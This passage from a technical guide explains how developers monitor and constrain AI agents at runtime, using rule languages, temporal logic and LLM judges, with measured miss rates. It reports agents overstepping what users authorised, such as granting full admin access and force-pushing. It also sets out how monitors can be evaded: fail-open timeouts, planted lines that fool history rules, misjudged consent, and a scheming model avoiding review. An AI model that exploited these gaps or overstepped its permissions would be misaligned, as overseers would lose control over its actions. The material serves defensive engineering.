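Every refund eventually reaches the payment system, whichever agent or program sent it, so a rule there covers routes that the harness may miss. Code repositories offer a similar last check. Claude Code's auto mode normally lets the agent push to any branch of the repository it is working in, but Anthropic notes that the repository's own branch protection still applies. If the owner has blocked direct pushes to the main branch, the agent can't make one even if the classifier approves it.

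The payment system also has the most current data, including refunds clerks have made by hand. It can look up earlier refunds and make the new payment in a single operation, so no other refund can be made in between. The lookup adds almost no delay.

The payment system lacks the history of the run, such as where the agent found the card number. Unless the harness sends that history with the request, the system can enforce only rules about the payment itself. The shop may also have little say over those rules if another company runs the system.

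### Waiting for a check or running it alongside

At most of these points, the developer can choose whether the agent waits for the check. In OpenAI's software, input guardrails run alongside the agent by default to save time, but developers can change one setting to make the agent wait. OpenAI warns that under the default, tools may already have run when a guardrail triggers. A late verdict from the maths homework filter wastes some computing, but it could waste money if the agent can make payments. At the speeds reported in *SAFETY SENTRY*, the refund agent needs more than ten seconds to reach step 4, so a quick check of the employee's instruction would normally finish first, but an agent that paid in its first step would not leave that much time.

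Waiting for a check makes sense before an action that is hard to reverse. Asynchronous checking suits reads and slow reviews that search the whole history for a pattern over many steps. Developers can also combine the two. The shop could start a review of the customer's mail as soon as step 1 ends, let the agent read the records meanwhile, and have the harness hold the refund until the review finishes. If the review takes less time than the reads, the agent doesn't have to wait.

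### When the check itself fails

A synchronous check can crash, time out or return something unreadable. A system that then lets the action through is said to fail open, and one that refuses it is said to fail closed. Products differ in their defaults, and Claude Code uses both. The table compares its hooks and classifier with three other mechanisms: an outside service that companies can attach to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents; OpenAI's Guardrails library; and the policy service in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which decides whether an agent's calls may run.

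| Check | What happens by default without a verdict | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Outside service in Copilot Studio | The call runs after one second | Block |
| Hook before a tool call in Claude Code | The call continues to the normal permission checks | Block |
| Classifier in Claude Code's auto mode | The call does not run | Already strict |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | The run continues as if the check had found nothing | Raise an error |
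| Policy service in *No Decision Without a Record* | The call runs, after the software has recorded the gap on disk | Refuse the call |

Four of the five fail open by default. Combined with Microsoft's time limit, that default can easily make a working monitor ineffective. The slower monitor in *SAFETY SENTRY* took 1.57 seconds on average, so in Copilot Studio it would often answer too late, and the call would run anyway under the default setting.

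The settings are also easy to misread. OpenAI labels the open setting "fail-safe" and the closed one "fail-secure". Anthropic warns that a mistyped file path can keep a hook from running, in which case Claude Code shows an error and continues with the call. A hook that runs but exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, doesn't normally block the call either, because Claude Code reserves code 2 for blocking. Developers who want a hook to enforce a rule should set `onFailure` to "block", then break the hook on purpose to see whether the call stops.

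Failing open keeps the agents working when the monitor is down. That matters if a single outage would otherwise stop all of them, but it removes the protection during the outage. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes basing the response on each action's risk. If the monitor takes too long, the system blocks high-risk actions and opens an urgent case for review. Lower-risk actions may go ahead if the system logs and escalates them. After repeated timeouts, the whole deployment switches to a restricted mode so that a slow monitor doesn't disrupt the rest of the system.

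Claude Code does something similar with its tiers. Anthropic's *Error reference* explains that when the classifier is overloaded, reads and project edits continue because they don't need it. Other actions wait, and the agent receives a message suggesting that it try again shortly. If the conversation is too long for the classifier to read, an interactive session asks the user instead. OpenAI's Codex also distinguishes a timeout from a denial, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The agent can then treat the problem as a delay and doesn't need to look for another way to do the task.

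These failures need their own category in the records. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* calls an action "unevaluated" if the check never reached a verdict. If the shop counted such actions as compliant, a monitor that was down for half the month could appear to have worked very well.

### Placing the refund agent's checks

The refund and the mail need the strictest checks, because the shop can't reliably undo either. The other checks mostly keep bad information from reaching those two steps, or catch what the harness misses.

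| Intervention point | Check | If the check fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first model call | Does the instruction name an order? | Continue | No money can move yet, and later checks cover the refund |
| After the model's output | None | – | The refund details and the mail's text appear in full in the tool calls |
| Before the reads in steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Only a fixed list of permitted tools | Refuse | Reads have no side effects, so a monitor would add delay for little benefit |
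| After the customer's mail arrives | Scan for planted instructions and mark the text as the customer's | Continue with a warning | The mail can mislead the model but cannot move money by itself |
| Before a batch that contains a refund | Compare the card and amount with the customer's record, look up earlier refunds, and have a monitor read the history | Hold the batch | The complete request and its history are available, and the money is still in the shop |
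| Inside the refund tool | Look up earlier refunds again and pause if one exists | Refuse | The check also covers any other agent that uses the tool |
| Before the mail in step 6 | Does the payment system show the refund that the mail confirms? | Hold the mail and alert a clerk | Nobody can unsend a false confirmation, but the customer still needs an answer |
| At a handover to a sub-agent | None while there is one agent; later, compare each delegated refund with the employee's instruction | Refuse | Inside the sub-agent's run, the task would look as if a user had authorised it |
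| At the sandbox boundary | Block every connection except those the four tools need | Refuse | The agent has no legitimate reason to contact anything else |
| In the payment system | Refuse refunds above what the customer has paid, and ignore repeats of the same request | Refuse | The rule applies whichever route the request took |
| Alongside the run | Review the whole history for patterns | Continue and alert a clerk | The review is too slow to hold up each step, and the checks on side effects still apply |

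## Writing rules over the history of a run

Several of the checks planned for the refund agent compare a request with the run's history and the shop's systems. A developer can write each one as a rule with three parts: a trigger (the event that makes the harness evaluate the rule), a condition on the history and the present state, and a response for when the condition holds. If ordinary code evaluates the rule, the same history and state always produce the same verdict, and the shop can look up afterwards why the rule stopped a refund.

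### Trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a small rule language around these three parts. In their introductory example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new employee might also be called Bob, so a rule pauses any transfer to someone who isn't a verified family member until the user confirms it. A similar rule for the refund agent could look like this:

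```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check !card_in_customer_record
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The harness checks this rule whenever the agent requests a refund. The condition `card_in_customer_record` is a function that the shop's developer writes, and the exclamation mark negates it, so the rule applies when the card is not in the record. A rule can have several conditions, all of which must hold. Besides asking the user, AgentSpec can stop the agent, carry out a different action or make the model re-examine its plan. Rules can also apply when the environment changes or the agent finishes its task.

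Wang and colleagues tested such rules on three kinds of agents. The rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code, all hazardous actions in ten categories of robot tasks, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. Checking the rules took milliseconds. But people who know what hazards a benchmark contains can write rules to match, so these results are weak evidence that rules would stop hazards nobody anticipated.

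The card rule needs only the current call and one lookup. Other rules concern the order of events, so the monitor has to store something about earlier steps to check them.

### Two rules for the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants to enforce two rules:

1. The agent must not refund an order before it has read the duplicate charge.
2. The agent must not send mail to an outside address after it has read confidential records.

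Temporal logic is a notation for statements about order in time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. `G p` means that p holds now and at every later step, and `F p` means that p holds now or at some later step. `p W q`, pronounced "p weak until q", means that p holds until q becomes true, or for the rest of the run if q never does. With `¬` for "not" and `→` for "if … then", the two rules become:

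```
Rule 1:  ¬refund(x) W duplicate_read(x)      for every order x
Rule 2:  G (confidential_read → G ¬mail_outside)
```

The formulas are short because the developer defines the terms separately:

- `refund(x)` is true when the agent requests a refund for order x.
- `duplicate_read(x)` becomes true when the customer-record tool returns two equal charges for order x and no refund.
- `confidential_read` becomes true when that tool returns any customer's record.
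- `mail_outside` is true when the agent requests a mail to an address that belongs neither to the shop nor, according to the record, to the customer who placed the order.

The definition of "outside" needs care. If it meant every address except the shop's own, rule 2 would block the confirmation at the end of every proper refund, because the agent always reads the customer's record first.

Suppose the customer's mail asks for the confirmation to go to a new address, and the agent complies. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the history and checks whether the extended history would break either rule.

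| Step | Proposed call | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's mail | Holds; refunds still forbidden | Holds; outside mail still allowed |
| 2 | Read the customer's record | Holds; the result shows the duplicate, so a refund for order 1182 is now allowed | Holds; the result is confidential, so outside mail is now forbidden |
| 3 | Read older mail about the order | Holds | Holds |
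| 4 | Refund $80 to the card in the record | Holds, because of step 2 | Holds |
| 5 | Read the record again | Holds | Holds |
| 6 | Mail the confirmation to the new address | Holds | Broken, because the address isn't in the record |

The monitor stores one yes-or-no value per order for rule 1 and a single value for the run for rule 2, so it doesn't need to reread the whole run at each step. It keeps these values outside the model's text, so they aren't lost when the harness shortens the conversation.

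Both values change only when a result arrives. If the model requested the record and the refund in one batch, rule 1 would still forbid the refund, because the agent would have chosen it before seeing the charges. The `x` in rule 1 limits the permission to the order whose charges the agent has read.

### What a monitor can enforce

Rule 2 is almost identical to an example policy in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Schneider considered monitors that observe a program step by step and end it when the next step would break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens".

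More precisely, a policy is a safety property if every run that violates it contains a moment after which no continuation can repair the violation. Both refund rules are safety properties. Once the confirmation has gone to a stranger, nothing the agent does later can make the run comply.

Now consider the rule that a customer who gets a refund is eventually told about it:

```
G (refund(x) → F told(x))
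```

This rule is different, because a run that has paid the customer but not yet mailed her can still comply. Suppose the agent requests the refund at step 4. If the monitor ends the run before the payment, it prevents every proper refund. If it lets the payment through, the run might crash before the agent sends the mail. Ending the run after the payment but before the mail only guarantees that the mail is never sent. The halting monitor has no good option, because it can't predict how the run will continue. When it enforces rule 2 by ending the run at step 6, it breaks this rule by leaving the customer with her money but no message.

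A deadline doesn't guarantee that the agent will tell the customer. "The agent makes at most three further calls before it tells the customer" is a safety property, because any breach happens at a particular call. But a monitor can satisfy it by ending the run just before that call, again without the customer being told. Schneider describes the same gap in a policy for a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. A deadline of "within an hour" is even harder to enforce, because the hour will pass even if the monitor ends the run.

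*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) examines what monitors can enforce if they can do more than end the program. It compares four types of monitor, which correspond to different responses in the refund run.

| Monitor | Powers | Possible use in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | End the run | End it before the mail to the new address |
| Suppression | End the run or drop single actions | Drop that mail and let the agent continue |
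| Insertion | End the run or add actions | Send the customer a standard confirmation |
| Edit | All of these | Hold the refund until the agent has also requested the mail, then carry out both |

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to allow only compliant sequences and to preserve the meaning of runs that already comply. How much the extra powers add depends on how strictly one reads the second requirement. If the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before the program produces the next one, and the program can do anything in any order, all four types enforce only safety properties. If the monitor may delay actions, an edit monitor can enforce any property of finite runs that a computer can check, by holding actions back until the sequence so far is acceptable and then releasing them together. In one example, a market's monitor records that a customer has taken apples only once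 she has also paid.

Their later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), extends the analysis to programs that may never end. In this setting, an edit monitor can enforce rules that a monitor that can only halt cannot, such as requiring a program that does anything at all to eventually perform an audit.

These results only partly apply to agents, because an agent normally waits for the result of one call before choosing the next. To hold back the refund while the agent writes the mail, the harness would have to give the agent a fake payment confirmation, and the payment system might later decline the payment. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply.

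Adding an action is more practical. If a run ends after a refund and the agent hasn't mailed the customer, a program can send a standard confirmation. An occasional second mail does little harm, so the program doesn't have to work out whether the agent would have sent one. It should run separately from the harness, in case the harness is what crashed.

### Rules about order and current state

*AgentSpec* is mainly suited to rules about single actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a language for rules about several tool calls. Its `Before` rules require an earlier call, and its `After` rules require a later one. Both kinds can include conditions on the calls' arguments, tool results and the current state of the tools' data. In one example, an agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully identified the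 customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

Access to current state fixes a flaw in rule 1. If a clerk refunds the customer by hand after step 2, `duplicate_read` stays true and the rule permits a second refund. In Agent-C, the shop could add the condition that the payment system shows no refund at the time of the request.

Agent-C translates the rules and the history into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the proposed tool call follows the rules. If it doesn't, Agent-C makes the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can go back to the tool name or a single argument and generate from there. It cannot read the internal probabilities of commercial models, so it requests a complete new call from them. If the model produces no permitted call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error for the model to read.

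Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The table compares Agent-C with DynaGuard, a model that judges an agent's output against written policies, and with AgentSpec. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Safeguard | Conformance with the policy, average over open-weight models | Retail tasks completed by Qwen3-32B |
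|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.52% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.57% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% |

The stronger commercial models also broke the policy without enforcement. Agent-C raised the conformance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 77.4% to 100% and that of GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%, while the share of tasks completed rose by 3.4 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card she had paid with. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

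A score of 100% is expected of software that lets only permitted calls through. It shows that the enforcement works, but anyone adopting Agent-C would still need to check that their own rules express what they want.

### Severity and advice

*AgentLTL* assigns each rule a severity that determines whether the harness responds to a violation by logging it, sending the agent a correction or blocking the call. For the refund agent, the harness might log a skipped second look at the record in step 5, but block a refund request made before the first look. Rules containing "eventually" can't fail while a run is still going, so AgentLTL uses them only to score the finished run.

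The *AgentLTL* experiments compared three ways of handling violations. Seven open-weight models each made 360 runs per setting, on artificial workflows that required 2 to 50 tool calls. In the baseline, the software only scored the runs afterwards. In "block-and-warn", it blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. In "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

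Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models, most of all for the weakest, and slightly reduced it for two strong models. Soft-block was the worst setting for four models, because an agent can't correct its mistake after its run has ended. The agents rarely repeated a blocked call. Letting a repeated call through is reasonable if the worst outcome is a skipped step in an exercise, but not if a shop would pay a forbidden refund.

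An agent may still not know what to do after a warning. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, report that agents often keep attempting blocked calls and never finish the task. Their system, MENTOR, therefore also tells the agent which call would be allowed. In their example, a company's travel manual forbids flights under 500 km and requires a distance check before any booking. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the booking and points the agent to the distance check. If the agent makes a harmless call that doesn't advance the task, MENTOR lets it run and adds a suggestion.

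MENTOR finds these suggestions by treating the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses results. Before any run starts, it works through the possible positions and marks which tools would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring the agent closer to fulfilling its outstanding duties. A separate solver checks the arguments, such as the booking class, and can suggest permitted values.

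MENTOR also goes further than AgentLTL with "eventually" rules. It treats an unfulfilled rule as an open duty and prevents the agent from finishing while any duty remains. The refund agent couldn't close its run until it had told the customer. This still can't force the agent to send the mail. An agent that keeps doing other things will reach its turn limit, so the shop needs the standard confirmation as a fallback.

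Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks covering eight kinds of work. It outperformed the other safeguards they tried, and it made small open-weight models comply better than commercial models did without it.

### Rules can help the agent finish

Blocking a call can also save a task, as *Reason Less, Verify More* found with an agent that changes and cancels airline bookings. The booking tools accepted any correctly formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and in 78% of its failed runs it left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

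Four short checks blocked forbidden cancellations, wrong baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. The last check is an ordering rule much like rule 1. Across 250 runs, the share of successful tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second experiment with 750 new runs per condition, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check refused a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The smaller rise on the other 24 tasks could be chance. One check was right all 161 times it refused a call and accounted for nearly all of the gain. Another was right in only 5% of its refusals, which would be easy to miss from the overall result alone. The checks added little in a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden changes.

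A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same checks, though in one unrepeated experiment. The gain probably depends on how often an agent breaks a rule that code can check. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) built a similar check from the same airline policy in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. Their check raised the success rate of a 235-billion-parameter model from 39% to 54% but did not help a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely violated the policy.

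Rules can also require the agent to investigate before it acts. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ECLoop, which holds back an agent's changes to code until the run's history contains the evidence needed to support them. For each task, a language model proposes what the agent should look at, such as the other functions that call the one it wants to change. ECLoop discards any of these conditions that it can't tie to a specific part of the code. Fixed code then checks the remaining conditions against what the agent has actually opened and run, so the agent can't satisfy them by claiming that it investigated. If something is missing, ECLoop postpones the change and tells the agent what to examine.

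Xu and colleagues ran ECLoop on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, with two models in two harnesses. The share of problems solved rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points. The largest gain was for GPT-5-mini in one harness, from 56.2% to 68.0%. The agents also processed up to 12.1% less text, because they spent less effort on unproductive changes.

ECLoop can establish that the agent has seen the evidence, but not that the agent understood it. Rule 1 has the same limit. An agent that has read about two $80 charges can still request an $800 refund, so the shop also needs the check on the amount.

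### General rules and incomplete records

Writing separate rules for every agent takes work, so it would be convenient if a few general ones were enough. Kekatos and colleagues tested this with the five rules behind the error rates given earlier. The rules cover actions that destroy something, switch off a protection, commit money, send data outside or change a device or setting. In temporal logic, the first of them is:

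```
G (destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier step)
```

On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs overall, but the results varied widely with the type of work. In the travel tasks, which seldom involve payments or sending data, the rules caught only 16.5% of the attacks and flagged 11.1% of the harmless runs. Across recordings of 22 models, they caught between 48.4% and 91.7% of the successful attacks.

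Kekatos and colleagues also used STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. The rules flagged the final call in 347 of them, or 71.8%, but raised an earlier alarm in only 57. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms the rules would cause.

Three independently run monitoring programs flagged the same 347 attacks, which suggests that the choice of program matters little. What the records contain matters more. AgentDojo's recordings include no approvals, so a simple list of risky verbs would have reached the same verdicts as the temporal rules. The recordings also lack timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "the customer agreed within the last 24 hours". Before writing rules about approvals, the shop should make the harness record each approval with the person, the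 order and the time.

### Who writes the rules

Language models can write many of the rules, but the rules they write miss some cases. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's model o1 write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. For robots, 95.56% of what o1's rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The researchers' own rules had caught all of them. For driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

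MENTOR has one model translate the company's manual into rules and another write example runs labelled compliant or non-compliant. A program compares the rules' verdicts with the labels, and the models revise whatever disagrees. Anand and colleagues point out that the rules can match every label and still be incomplete, because both models may have overlooked the same requirement.

People make mistakes too, often in the definitions that the formulas rely on. Kekatos and colleagues initially identified approvals by searching for word fragments such as "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Their software also misclassified some read-only calls as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors without changing the formulas raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

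Schneider warns of a similar gap in rules against sending messages, which work only if their definition of "send" covers every way to send one. The refund agent has one mail tool, but its refund tool might also mail a receipt to an address that the agent supplies. If the developer forgets this, `mail_outside` stays false and rule 2 lets the receipt through.

Small rules make such errors easier to find. When several monitors run together, a call must satisfy all of them, so the shop can write one rule per concern and test each on recorded runs. The tests should include proper refunds as well as bad ones, because a rule that forbids everything would also satisfy rules 1 and 2.

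### When a model has to label the text

The conditions in rules 1 and 2 compare charges and addresses, which code can do reliably. Other conditions, such as whether a traveller has an urgent reason to fly, depend on the meaning of a text. MENTOR uses a language model to label such text, and the fixed rules then act on the labels, even when they are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their agents worked through projects in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. The researchers varied how strongly a record of the project's state influenced the agent. With a 235-billion-parameter model that did not reason before each turn, the share of projects without a mistake was:

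| What the agent received | Projects completed without a mistake |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 38% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% |
| An instruction for each turn, based on the record | 84% |
| The same instruction, with forbidden actions blocked | 98% |

A second call to the model identified which step each message referred to, correctly at least 99.7% of the time. Enforcement did worse on PM-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when it is time to do a task. There, showing the agent the record worked at least as well as enforcement, and a 35-billion-parameter model did worse with the labels enforced than with the conversation alone.

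The shop should therefore base its blocking rules on data wherever it can. "The record shows two equal charges for order 1182" is a better condition than "the customer has a justified complaint". If a condition depends on the meaning of a mail, an uncertain label is a reason to ask the clerk, who can read the mail.

### Outsiders can change what the rules read

A rule that relies on the history is only as trustworthy as the entries it uses. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checked where an agent had found a payee's details. An outsider could defeat a naive version of the rule by planting a single line in the material the agent read. This worked in 94–99% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying the details to the particular lookup that produced them. The new version resisted the planted line, caught as many attacks as before and raised no additional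 false alarms.

The definitions in the refund rules follow the same principle. `duplicate_read` depends on a result from the customer-record tool, so an email that describes two charges can't make it true. An approval should count only if the harness recorded it from a logged-in clerk.

This protects the rules only while outsiders can't change the trusted source. If customers can edit their address on the shop's website, someone who has taken over an account could enter a new address just before asking for a refund, and rule 2 would treat it as the customer's. The shop could have the rule accept only addresses that have been in the record for at least a day and send newer ones to a clerk.

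## Using a second model to judge the run

Developers use a second language model, called a judge, to answer questions about a run that code can't. The judge reads the run and gives a verdict. For example, code can check whether a card number is in the customer's record, but not whether an employee who wrote "sort this out for her" also meant to allow a $20 voucher. A judge is most useful for deciding what the user authorised and what outcome a series of steps is leading to.

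Anthropic reports that someone in its offices asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account. The judge in Claude Code compared the request with the role and stopped the action. A fixed rule against that role would also block it when a user asks for an administrator account. To cover every case, a developer would have to write a rule for each combination of request and role.

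Rules are still better than a second model for checking the order of events. Crosley, in *AI Agent Monitoring Needs Runtime Intervention*, summarises experiments by Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) in which temporal rules found more violations than language models acting as judges. The models did worse as the relevant events moved further apart and the number of constraints grew. The shop should therefore use code to check that the agent read the charges before the refund, and use a judge only for what code can't check.

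### The two stages of Claude Code's classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier judges the calls that the tiers described earlier don't settle, such as shell commands. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages.

1. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and outputs a single token (a word or part of one) that means "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it outputs "allow", the call runs.
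2. If it outputs "block", the model reads the same text again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only this second verdict can block the call.

Most calls never reach the second stage. When one does, the second stage needs less computation than a fresh check, because only the last instruction differs and the software can reuse most of what the first stage computed.

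Both stages work from the same written policy. A fixed part explains how to work out what an action does and how to interpret the user's permission. For example, if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier should judge what the script does. Customers can edit the other parts, which list the systems they trust, more than twenty kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in.

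Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The harmless set came from its employees' normal use of Claude Code. One harmful set contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user would have approved. The other contained artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
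| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first stage flagged, so it lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. It released about 95% of the false alarms, along with about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. That reduces interruptions from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless calls. A shop that issues 30 refunds a day might prefer to use only the first stage and have a clerk check the two or three false alarms each day.

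The 17% figure is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set is small because Anthropic can add an action only if Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone denies or later flags it. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

The classifier doesn't read tool results. A separate probe checks them and adds the warnings described earlier. An attacker would have to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and make it request a call that the classifier rates as both safe and in line with the user's wishes.

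### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a repository), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In another, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

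The refund agent's judge could make the same mistake. If an employee approves a refund to a new card for order 1182 in the morning, the history contains an approval that resembles the one needed for order 1183 in the afternoon. The harness can record the order number with each approval, and code can compare the numbers. The judge shouldn't have to decide whether the first approval covers the second order.

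By August 2026, Anthropic had introduced "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is in this category by default, and customers can add other actions. A user who still wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The shop could use a hard deny for refunds to cards that aren't in the customer's record, since a clerk can handle the few legitimate ones.

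Anthropic says that using a second model with a 17% miss rate is much better than running with no checks, but may be worse than having a person carefully review each action. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What more context added

The classifier made some of its mistakes because it lacked facts about the environment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding runs and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about whether a repository is public, whether the user has unsaved work, and where different kinds of data may go.

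Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic had fixed more than the cases Apollo shared.

The 7% can't be compared with the earlier 17% because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, whereas the overeager actions came from an agent trying to do its job. A malicious upload of company secrets may be easier to recognise than an ordinary deletion that goes slightly beyond the request. Anthropic also warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in normal use.

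### Codex's reviewer

Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. The reviewer is a second Codex agent, which can look up missing facts without changing anything, although OpenAI says it rarely looks anything up. In April 2026, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. OpenAI uses a separate agent because the main one is trained to complete the user's task, which puts pressure on it to treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

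The reviewer weighs the risk of the action against the user's permission. As OpenAI describes it, the reviewer can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high but the user has sufficiently authorised it. Trębacz and colleagues published these results:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, which users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Artificial overeager actions | Denied 90.3% |
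| Artificial attacks using planted instructions | Denied 99.3% |
| Harmful runs from the hard part of MonitoringBench | Denied at least one action in 96.1% |

The first result implies a false alarm rate of about 0.9%, if the users were right to approve those requests. The 99.3% covers only attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or alter data, the figure fell to 90.2%, although they often agreed with the reviewer that the additional attacks it missed weren't serious.

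Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, but this doesn't show that Auto-review is better at catching them. OpenAI's cases were artificial while Anthropic's were real, and the two products send different actions to their judges.

Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and testers misled it into approving commands. They also say it shouldn't be relied on against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or avoid review by staying inside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends reading the model's reasoning as an additional safeguard.

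A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. Codex adds a record of the approval to what the reviewer reads, so the reviewer doesn't have to infer consent from the conversation. The retry still goes through review, and the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Newer tests of both judges

Anthropic commissioned a test of both products from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The testers planted hostile instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each scenario ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with the permission checks switched off, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier works. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.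 Auto-review mode also keeps the sandbox, which full access removes, so the sandbox may account for some of the difference. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards, which could change the result.

Yang and colleagues tested later versions in November 2026. Claude Code's classifier then ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and Codex's reviewer on GPT-5.6 Luna. As mentioned earlier, they approved most of the actions outside the permitted scope. They also blocked many permitted ones:

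| Judge | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% (11 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
| Codex | 7% (6 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |

Chance could explain the difference between the two rates in both products, so there was no clear evidence that either judge could tell forbidden actions from permitted ones on these tasks. The companies' own tests contained actions such as leaking secrets, which are suspicious under almost any instructions. Yang and colleagues used routine jobs such as deleting old files, where the action was wrong only because of a limit that the user usually hadn't stated.

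A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's judge with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but false alarms on 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Anyone who replaces the model behind a judge should therefore count refusals separately and measure both error rates again.

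Yang and colleagues also found a weakness in how Codex combines risk and permission. After they added the permitted scope to the requests, the reviewer rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In explaining 15 of those 16 approvals, it described the action as reversible, limited or small.

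The reviewer had therefore identified the lack of permission and approved the actions anyway. If the shop's judge worked this way, it might approve an $80 refund to a stranger because the amount is small. The shop could have the judge report permission and risk separately, and let code combine them. The code would then hold any refund for which the judge reported missing permission, whatever the amount.

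### OpenAI's monitor over whole runs

The classifier and Auto-review each judge one proposed action, though they can read some of what came before it. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model judges the whole run, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user.

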